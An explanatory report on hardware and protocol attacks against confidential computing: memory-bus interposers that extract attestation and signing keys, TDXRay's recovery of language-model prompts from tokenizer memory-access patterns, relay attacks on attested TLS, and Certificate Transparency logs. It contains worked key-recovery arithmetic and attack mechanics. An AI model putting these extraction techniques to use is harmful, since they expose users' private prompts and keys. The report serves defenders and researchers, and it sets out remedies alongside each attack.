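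The researchers tested SGX and TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. They also got unprotected workloads to pass the checks of NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking NVIDIA's chip. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 and the fourth and fifth Xeon generations as affected.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because the team bought old laboratory instruments second-hand. Lee, Jung and colleagues had carried out a similar attack on SGX in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), for which Chuang and colleagues cite a price of around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

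An attacker needs physical access to the server to fit the interposer. They also need control of the operating system, to place the protected program's data in the part of memory the device monitors and to keep the program slow enough for the device to follow. Requiring this control does little to limit the attack, since TEEs exist to protect data from a hostile operating system.

### Why repeated values show through the encryption

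The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. Intel's processors use a standard method called AES-XTS, in which the encrypted value C depends only on the key K, the memory address A and the stored value V:

```
C = E(K, A, V)
```

Suppose a program keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at address A and writes to it three times. With made-up ciphertexts, someone watching the memory bus would see this:

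```
write 1    "no"     5e 91 0c 7a
write 2    "yes"    c3 27 f8 14
write 3    "no"     5e 91 0c 7a
```

The observer does not have the key but can see that the third answer is the same as the first. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with "no", all three answers are plain. An encryption method that mixed in a counter n, increased at every write, would prevent this:

```
C = E(K, A, n, V)
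```

The third write would then look unrelated to the first, even though the value and the address were the same.

Intel (2026) acknowledges the problem in a technical paper and calls the method a codebook. An attacker who sees enough traffic can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for each 16-byte block. The dictionary is useful only where a block takes few possible values. If a program stores a random 128-bit key once, the attacker has nothing to compare it with and has to find a moment when the program handles the secret in small pieces.

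Digital signatures provide one. To sign with an elliptic curve, software picks a secret number k for each signature and multiplies a fixed point on the curve by k. To save time, the software fills a small table with partial results, then works through k a few bits at a time, picking one table entry for each group of bits. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k needs 64 picks. An observer who can recognise the 16 entries by their ciphertexts can read off k four bits at a time.

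Anyone who learns k can work out the private key d. In the common scheme ECDSA, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The hash h of the message and the modulus n are also public:

```
signing              s = (h + r·d) / k    (mod n)
rearranged for d     d = (s·k − h) / r    (mod n)
```

Suppose n = 23, h = 10, r = 4 and s = 3, and the observer has learned that k = 5. Then s·k − h is 5. Dividing by 4 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 4 × 6 leaves a remainder of 1. The private key is therefore 5 × 6 = 30 modulo 23, or 7. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key after observing one signing operation.

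Two existing defences did not stop the attack. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on the AMD machine. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the secret is, which stops timing attacks but does not change what crosses the bus. AMD's newest chips also hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a probe on the bus does not go through the hypervisor.

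### What Intel gave up for capacity

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, used a counter that changed at every write. The processor kept these counters in ordinary memory, where an attacker could tamper with them, so it protected each group with another counter one level up. This formed a tree, with the top counters kept inside the processor. To pass off an old value as current, an attacker would also have had to roll back every counter above it, including one inside the processor.

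In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, first published by Intel in March 2021, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel (2025) explain why the company dropped the tree for servers. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight, but the processor has to fetch more counters to check a read, and the counters take up memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. Three extra levels would give a factor of only 512, so the old design would have needed four. Caching would have avoided some of the extra fetches, but Intel decided that removing the tree was the better way to speed up SGX.

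Intel replaced it with lower-overhead protections against hostile software. Every line of memory carries a mark showing whether protected software wrote it, and firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same location. Johnson and colleagues compared the two designs and wrote that the new one does not protect against hardware attacks that alter or replay memory. They also wrote that it keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing. Their description fits TEE.fail quite closely, although researchers did not disclose that attack until more than four years later.

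### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who reads a server's memory gets the data on that server. An attestation key is much more valuable to the attacker, because other people's computers rely on it to check a server before sending it their data.

On an Intel server, a small enclave signed by Intel holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key and used it to certify attestation keys they had created. They could then sign a report describing any software, on any computer, with no TEE running. The server they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to machines with all current security fixes, so a verifier that required a fully patched machine would have accepted the reports.

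The attacker therefore doesn't need physical access to the victim's server. They can buy one genuine Intel machine, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a trusted service. Customers who check the attestation will find a valid signature and send their data to an ordinary computer whose owner can read everything. Intel can revoke the key's certificate, but only after someone notices the theft and reports it. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the revocation may then take some time to reach verifiers.

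The attack was less severe on AMD because the keys that Chuang and colleagues took from the Zen 5 machine belonged to the guest's own software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using firmware flaws to steal AMD's attestation secret without access to the memory bus. The attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026), which lets a malicious hypervisor forge valid reports, does not need that access either.

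In the NVIDIA demonstration, Chuang and colleagues used one stolen key to forge the processor's report, so they could replace the virtual machine's software, which normally checks the GPU. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run two applications, a tool for Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, that passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protection. Someone typing a prompt into that front end would have had no sign that the machine's owner could read it. Both applications used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software inside TDX, and the researchers say they could break TDX's guarantees for everything that depends on dstack.

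The same team attacked two blockchain services. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions without letting the operator exploit their contents, and it processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator with a forged attestation could see transactions early and trade ahead of them undetected. Secret Network runs contracts on encrypted data, and each of its validating computers keeps the same master key in an enclave. The researchers read a private key directly from one computer's enclave, without needing an attestation key, and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

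### Related attacks on the memory bus

Shortly before TEE.fail, researchers disclosed two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, also records memory traffic passively, and its Georgia Tech and Purdue team shares members with the TEE.fail team. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how WireTap extracts keys from SGX. *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a news digest, reports that extracting an attestation key takes about 45 minutes.

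Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News (2025) reported that its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and later redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. Intel's firmware checks for duplicate addresses only at start-up, so it does not detect the redirection.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of active attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. DDR5's new command format had made address redirection impractical, so DDRop instead makes the memory discard chosen writes without alerting the processor, which continues to read the old value. That value decrypts correctly, and without counters the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. Johnson and colleagues had listed lost writes among the attacks that the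 original SGX tree would catch, although they had in mind software that changed the memory's settings.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key from SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Reads and changes SGX memory; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from SEV-SNP guests |
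| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Reads and changes TDX memory and forges TDX attestations; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

DDRop forges an attestation without stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine that contains a back door and overwrites the stored measurement of its software with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signs the false measurement. DDRop is harder to notice than TEE.fail because it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the bus.

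### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD did not treat TEE.fail as a flaw in their products because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel said the research did not change its earlier position, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

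The companies had documented this limit in advance. But Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. A cloud company owns the building and employs the people who replace faulty memory modules. If a TEE protects data from the cloud company only as long as nobody there opens the server, the claim that even the provider cannot read the data is too strong.

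How much TEE.fail matters depends on who runs the machine. It is a decisive problem for the many blockchain services that let anyone join with their own server, provided it has a valid attestation. The person with the most to gain from an attack then has unlimited time alone with the hardware, so a threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out the main threat.

The case of a large cloud provider is less clear. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article, describes the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive about company policy, but much less so about a bribed technician or a government order. De Meulemeester and colleagues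 list insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to get an interposer into a server, and DDRop needs only one short visit to the machine. KU Leuven also mentions large-scale government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed. A TEE still makes all of these harder, because someone has to tamper with particular machines and risk discovery, whereas an administrator could copy data from an ordinary server remotely.

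Customers usually cannot tell which of these situations they are in, because an attestation does not show where the machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Ars Technica, "We don't know where the hardware is."

### Proving who holds the machine

Since TEE.fail, most of the practical work has aimed to close this gap. Each processor has a unique identifier, which a verifier can check against a list of machines that a trusted organisation says it controls. A key stolen from a server that is not on the list is then useless, because the key's certificate contains that server's identifier. Apple's ledger of hardware on Google Cloud and Meta's log of authorised processors both work this way.

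Sakurai compares several general versions. AMD can give a registered cloud company its own attestation key, so that a report shows which company runs the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for each of its servers, but only for Intel's TEEs. The design in *Proof of Cloud* links the processor's report to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, which adds roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM report. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register of processors and their locations, and its members vote on additions. In Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor's identifier. It works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on an Intel server.

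All of these proposals defend against an outsider with their own server, but not against the organisation that signs the certificates, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach its machines. Customers who adopt them in effect accept the vendors' view, since they now trust the data centre's owner as well as the chip maker. This is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears intruders, but it gives up part of what confidential computing was supposed to offer. Proof of location also doesn't stop a hostile hypervisor from exploiting leaks through software alone.

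### Repairing the encryption

Protecting memory from the operator requires changes to the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot alter the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a chip after sale. Servers already in use will therefore stay exposed for as long as they run.

Newer Intel processors have an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each line of memory. A random change to a line has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the check value. Intel says this mode helps against the kind of address redirection that Battering RAM uses. It does not stop TEE.fail, because the encryption is still deterministic, or replay, because an old line still matches its old check value. With the mode on, DDRop can no longer tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but it can still forge the attestation of the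 attacker's own. The check values also take up memory otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

Programmers can protect particular secrets by mixing a new random value into the data at every write. Intel warns in a technical paper that adding randomness once only makes the observer's dictionary larger, and that varying it each time takes extra storage. The method might be practical for a signing key, but hardly for the whole memory of a virtual machine running a language model.

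A fuller repair would restore some form of the protection that Intel removed. In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) propose replacing the single tall tree of counters with many small trees of check values. Their processor uses data as soon as it arrives and verifies it afterwards, which hides much of the delay. They report that their design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative. *SecDDR* (2022) would have the processor and the memory module agree on a secret key whenever the server starts and use it to authenticate the traffic between them. The memory module would need its own cryptographic circuits and a certificate from its maker or a third party, so customers would have to trust one more company.

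As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. One reason is that Intel has abandoned the one SGX design that resisted these attacks, partly because it performed poorly. Some proposals for controlling AI chips instead put the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, so that an attacker cannot easily reach the connections.

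## TDXRay and diverted connections: leaks that leave memory encryption intact

TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the way processors encrypt memory. Two results from 2026 show that a TEE can also fail while its encryption works as designed. In TDXRay, software on the host recovered prompts to a language model by observing which parts of memory the model's program used. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors showed that a client can receive a genuine attestation from one machine and then send its data to another.

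### How memory access reveals a prompt

*TDXRay*, a paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examines what a hostile host can learn about a virtual machine (the guest) protected by Intel TDX. The attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access to the hardware and cannot read the guest's memory. The host still decides when the guest runs, manages its memory and shares the processor's caches with it. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. By combining several signals from these sources, the host could tell which line the guest had just used, but not what it contained.

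How much this reveals depends on the program. If a program uses the same lines in the same order whatever its input, the host learns nothing about the input. But a language model's tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table, so where it reads in memory depends on the text.

Suppose the whole vocabulary is five words, each on its own cache line:

```
line 1    "my"
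line 2    "chest"
line 3    "knee"
line 4    "hurts"
line 5    "itches"
```

If a user types "my chest hurts", the tokenizer might read memory lines 1, 2 and 4. The host cannot decrypt those lines, but it can see which ones were read and in what order. Anyone who has that sequence and knows which word is on each line can reconstruct the sentence.

Real vocabularies have more than 100,000 entries. Several entries can share a line, and a search for one may pass through others. The researchers could usually resolve these ambiguities because the table's layout follows a public rule. Tokenizers also look up many fragments of a word before selecting one, which adds irrelevant entries to the trace. The team used a commercial language model to pick out the original prompt.

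A protected GPU does not help, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Encrypting the model does not help either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, and companies that adapt a public model usually keep its original vocabulary. A company that built its own private vocabulary would avoid this version of the attack, but the researchers consider that rare.

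### What the researchers recovered

The team tested llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, with small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. They gave each model 500 single-sentence questions, once each, and scored the recovered text by how many single-character changes would turn it into the original:

```
similarity = 1 − (changes needed / length of the longer text)
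```

A 50-character question with two wrong characters scores 96%. Another test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts, and a recovered number counted only if every digit was right.

| | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with a similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
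| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

These figures assume the host has already mapped where the vocabulary sits in memory. That took about six hours for Llama, and the host would have to repeat it whenever the program restarted. After that, the host needed to observe each prompt only once. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

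The set-up favoured the attacker. The virtual machine had one processor core and handled one prompt at a time. A commercial service handles many people's prompts at once, often with different software, which would probably make the traces harder to separate. The small size of the models matters much less, because larger models in the same families use much the same tokenizers.

### Who has to fix it

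Hornetz and colleagues reported their findings to Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. On the project's website, they report that all three Xeon generations they tested are affected, including Xeon 6. They tested only Intel's design.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement from April, attributes the leak to memory accesses that depend on secrets and says developers can prevent it inside the TEE by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published in May, describes the techniques as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD also advises developers to avoid letting secret data determine which memory a program reads.

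This advice is correct, and programmers who write encryption libraries have followed it for years. But a company that moves its existing software unchanged into a confidential virtual machine will be running a tokenizer that wasn't designed to resist a hostile host. Hornetz and colleagues also point out that developers have lacked practical, general-purpose tools for finding such leaks.

Intel tries to make side channels harder to exploit, with mixed success. In an older technique called single-stepping, the host interrupts the guest after every instruction to observe it in fine detail. Intel improved its defence against this, but *TDXploit*, a 2025 paper, then defeated the improved version with an accuracy above 99.99%. Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, which makes a long attack easy to notice. Intel has said it will fix the flaw, but TDXRay does not use single-stepping.

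Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers at Google use TDX, but they are less exposed to TDXRay than that suggests. The attack needs a hostile host, and Apple requires public logging of the host's software as well as the guest's.

### Making memory access independent of the data

The simplest remedy is to read the whole table every time. To look up "chest", the program reads all five lines and compares each with the word. It sets m to 1 for the line that matches and 0 for the others, and computes:

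```
result = m1·1 + m2·2 + m3·3 + m4·4 + m5·5
       = 0·1  + 1·2  + 0·3  + 0·4  + 0·5   =  2
```

The host sees entries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 being read whatever the user typed. Reading all 128,256 entries for each lookup would be very slow, so practical designs use oblivious RAM, which keeps entries in random places and moves them after use. Each lookup then touches only a small part of the table, and the places it touches look random. The messaging app Signal already uses data structures of this general kind to find which of a user's contacts have accounts.

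Hornetz and colleagues put the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary into such a structure. Lookups took between 52 and 369 times as long as with an ordinary table, but each still took only microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds per token, the lookups for a 1,000-token prompt would take a hundredth of a second, far less than the model takes to answer. The team measured this on a desktop processor, not inside a TDX machine, and they expect long prompts to need a more efficient method.

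Every entry must also be the same size, and Llama's longest token takes 128 bytes. A lower limit would save space but exclude longer tokens. A 16-byte limit would exclude tokens that make up only 0.045% of a large sample of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit would exclude 10%, and the tokenizer would have to build those words from smaller pieces.

The remedy covers only the tokenizer. The host can still roughly estimate a prompt's length by counting lookups, and the researchers say the same attack could recover the model's answers as the program turns tokens back into text. Developers would have to find and rewrite every piece of code that leaks this way. The remedy would not have stopped TEE.fail, which recognised values by their ciphertext rather than their location.

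Partial measures with less overhead include arranging the table by a secret random rule, or having the guest watch for the unusually high number of memory faults that TDXRay causes. The researchers think that only hardware changes would remove the leak in general. One such change they suggest is for Intel to let a guest lock its memory layout while it runs, since many virtual machines never need the host to rearrange it.

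### A genuine attestation on the wrong connection

TDXRay's victims were connected to the right machine, but a connection can also be diverted to the wrong one. Sardar's work concerns attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

In TLS, the two sides first agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Both use the same prime p and base g. The client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, the server picks y and sends g^y, and each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number. Both arrive at g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot work out. The exchange does not identify the server to the client, so an ordinary server also sends a certificate with its name and signs the exchange with the private key that matches the certificate.

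Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two designs, one of them Intel's, that send attestation evidence in place of the certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. Suppose a hospital wants to connect to a machine at a provider it trusts. An attacker has a second machine that runs the same approved software and has a genuine TEE, which the attacker has broken into. If the attacker can redirect network traffic, they can send the hospital's connection to the second machine. The hospital's checks still pass because the attestation is genuine and the measurements match, and there is no server name to check. Sardar and his co-authors call this a diversion attack.

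In a relay attack, the attacker borrows the attestation of an honest machine. Take p = 23 and g = 5, which are far too small for real use, and put the attacker between the client and the server:

```
client      x = 6      sends 5^6  =  8
attacker    z = 3      sends 5^3  = 10  in both directions
server      y = 15     sends 5^15 = 19

client and attacker share    10^6 = 8^3   = 6
attacker and server share    19^3 = 10^15 = 5      (all mod 23)
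```

There are now two connections, one between the client and the attacker with the secret 6, and one between the attacker and the server with the secret 5. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the server. The server returns a signed report containing that nonce and the correct measurements, and the attacker passes the report to the client. Everything in the report is accurate, but the client is about to encrypt its data with a key derived from 6, which the attacker knows.

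If the server had put a hash of the shared secret in the report's free data field, the client would have found the hash of 5 where it expected the hash of 6 and ended the connection. The protection therefore depends on what the server puts in that field.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven choices for that field, all in designs that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, they found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists which systems used each choice.

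| Contents of the data field | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's ordinary TLS greeting | Meta's Private Processing, as first analysed |
| Nonce the client creates for the attestation | None listed |
| Value derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and the derived value | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
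| Attestation nonce, server's public key and the derived value | A draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |

None of these values contains the secret that the two sides share, but some of the systems are harder to attack than others. If the report contains only a number from the client (a nonce), an attacker can forward it. If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker must sign the handshake with the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. Sakurai draws the same distinction, calling the nonce-only designs weak and noting that relay attacks on the others require a leaked key.

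Sakurai assumes that such a leak would require a physical attack, and therefore that proof of who holds the machine also protects against relay. This is probably too optimistic. TDXRay recovered an encryption key using software alone, although from a cipher implementation that researchers use as a benchmark because it leaks. A key can also be guessable from the start. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A key generated from those numbers would be weak, but the attestation would still be valid, because the hardware signs the contents of the data field without checking how the software produced them.

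Part of the problem is that TLS derives its keys in sequence, and the server sends its evidence before the last key, which encrypts the customer's data, has been derived. The researchers distinguish three strengths of binding: to the Diffie-Hellman secret, to the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and to the key that protects the client's data. They conclude that attestation inside the handshake can reach the middle level at best.

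### CVE-2026-33697 and the replies

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is narrower than most accounts of the flaw. It covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for joint computation on private data. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a related processor flaw. No patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the CVE together with Meta's and Edgeless's systems, which the entry does not cover.

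OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with TEE.fail, which has no CVE, and with other attacks on confidential computing that scored between 2.5 and 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is not very convincing. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD rule physical attacks out of scope, so the missing score doesn't mean it is harmless. An attacker might well need something like TEE.fail to get the key that this flaw requires. Someone who can extract keys from a TEE may also be able to read the customer's data there directly, although a leak too slow to copy a whole database can be enough to steal a key, because keys are short.

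Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that their system is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, but that a sound design should not depend on one assumption. They note that each connection uses a new key, which leaves an attacker little time, and that nobody can forge the measurements without the hardware's attestation key. They plan to tie the evidence to the handshake in a way the researchers proposed, and to look into attesting after the handshake.

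In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, which its developers rated 9.1. According to one, the client could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty. This was an ordinary missing check, much like those Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's service, and finding it did not require a formal proof.

Among the other affected parties, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its project in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory the same month acknowledging that its attestation was vulnerable to relay attacks. Privasys, a smaller vendor, published its first five advisories on 3 September and switched to attestation after the handshake the next day. Meta does not appear to have replied in public, but its updated specification adds a separate nonce and the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues still judge both Meta's and Edgeless's systems vulnerable. Miladinovic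 and colleagues note that Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack and had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. He argues that the flaw lies in one way of building a protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. His company, Anjuna, sells a competing design in which a machine must pass attestation before it receives a secret, and clients connect only to machines that hold the secret. He is right about where the flaw lies, but Anjuna's design keeps some of the same risk because the secret must first reach the right TEE, presumably encrypted under a key that must not leak.

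### Work on a repair

The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when all the keys exist and the server can include a value derived from them in its report. They add that a long-lived connection needs fresh attestations from time to time anyway, so attesting during the handshake requires a second, unnecessary mechanism. However, Miladinovic and colleagues note that attesting after the handshake means data can start to flow before the attestation has finished.

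*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way around this, called TLSLatch. The client sends its greeting as usual but holds back everything after it while the server produces evidence that its half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine. In the example above, the evidence would cover the number 19, so a client that had received 10 from the attacker would detect the mismatch and send nothing more. If the attacker passed on the 19 instead, the client would accept it, but the attacker could not work out the secret without knowing y.

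An IETF working group is writing a standard for binding attestation to the TLS connection. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires this binding and commits the group to formal analysis alongside the specification. Sardar (2026) calls it the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The charter also forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which may rule out the repair Cocos AI plans to adopt, because that repair alters the message in which the server signs the handshake.

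In one of the proposals, attestation happens after the handshake and uses an existing TLS feature called exported authenticators. Yaron Sheffer presented it in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF's SEAT group. A rival draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds an option to repeat it later. Both had new versions in September 2026. By then the group had adopted only a document on use cases, so vendors who wanted to fix their products had to choose a design before there was a standard.

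In both TDXRay and the relay attack, the client's attestation check correctly succeeds. A valid attestation establishes that genuine hardware loaded certain software and signed the data that the software supplied. Keeping the client's data private also requires that the software not leak it through memory accesses and that the connection end inside the attested machine, but customers tend to take attestation alone as proof that nobody else can read what they send. Attestation can help prevent the leak because the measurement identifies the exact tokenizer, so a client could refuse any version that reviewers have not checked for data-dependent memory access. A list of approved software cannot establish where the connection ends, because the honest server in a relay attack is running approved software.

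## Certificate Transparency: a public log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

A website guards against diverted connections with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs, and nearly any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any site. An intruder who takes over one CA can therefore impersonate sites that have never dealt with it. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that makes certificates visible to everyone, so a domain's owner can find false ones.

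### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the case, found that an intruder entered the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others.

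DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a heavily protected room. This did not help much, because staff activated the keys with smartcards, and while a key was active the intruder could get the module to sign with it. DigiNotar's log files were stored on the eight servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries might still be useful evidence, but their absence did not prove that nothing had happened.

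DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered Google's subdomains. For weeks someone used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, though this figure is very approximate because it comes from counting internet addresses. According to Bits of Freedom (2011), a Dutch digital-rights group, DigiNotar kept the breach secret and admitted it only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning about the certificate and posted a message on a forum. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, records that the attack bankrupted the company.

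For the seven weeks between the first false certificate and the public discovery on 28 August, Google had no way to look up which certificates DigiNotar had signed in Google's name.

### Making the record public

A team led by Google designed the remedy, and Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the first specification. A certificate usually goes through these steps:

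1. The CA sends a log a precertificate, which has the contents of the certificate it intends to issue but which browsers will not accept.
2. The log's operator checks that the precertificate leads back to a recognised CA, and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, conventionally 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCT into the finished certificate.
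4. The browser checks the SCTs and rejects a certificate that has too few.
5. The owner of the domain, or a service working for the owner, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that nobody asked for.

An intruder like DigiNotar's would now have to submit the false certificate to the logs, where Google can find it within about a day, or browsers would refuse it. The logs do not stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, and the certificate keeps working until somebody notices and acts. However, Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that watches the logs, credits them with exposing several untrustworthy CAs that browsers then dropped. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), he says that false certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed.

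Some CAs used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs, although browsers would then show warnings. According to DigiCert's *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*, this large CA has logged all its publicly trusted website certificates, including test certificates, since 1 June 2026, and customers cannot opt out.

### Building a Merkle tree

A log operator could keep the entries in a hash chain, but anyone checking an early entry would then need the hashes of everything after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by joining the hashes in pairs. There are two rules, where H is the hash function (SHA-256 in the 2013 specification) and || again means joining values end to end:

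```
record d                  H(0x00 || d)
pair of hashes x and y    H(0x01 || x || y)
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish records from pairs of hashes. Without them, a forger could join a pair of hashes from the tree into a 64-byte string and present it as a record. That string would hash to a value already in the tree, so a proof would succeed for a record that nobody had submitted.

With eight certificates, d1 to d8, the operator first hashes each one and then works upwards:

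```
h1 = H(0x00 || d1)     and so on, up to h8

h12   = H(0x01 || h1 || h2)
h34   = H(0x01 || h3 || h4)
h56   = H(0x01 || h5 || h6)
h78   = H(0x01 || h7 || h8)

h1234 = H(0x01 || h12 || h34)
h5678 = H(0x01 || h56 || h78)

top   = H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)

                      top
                 /           \
           h1234               h5678
          /     \             /     \
       h12       h34       h56       h78
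      /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the top value together with the number of records and the time. If the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below it, so seven records divide into four and three. The number of records determines the shape of the tree, so two people with the same list compute the same top value.

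### Proving that a record is in the log

Suppose someone has certificate d3 and the signed top value, and wants to know whether the log contains d3. They do not need the other seven certificates. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the person computes:

```
h3    = H(0x00 || d3)
h34   = H(0x01 || h3 || h4)          h4 from the operator
h1234 = H(0x01 || h12 || h34)        h12 from the operator
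top   = H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)    h5678 from the operator
```

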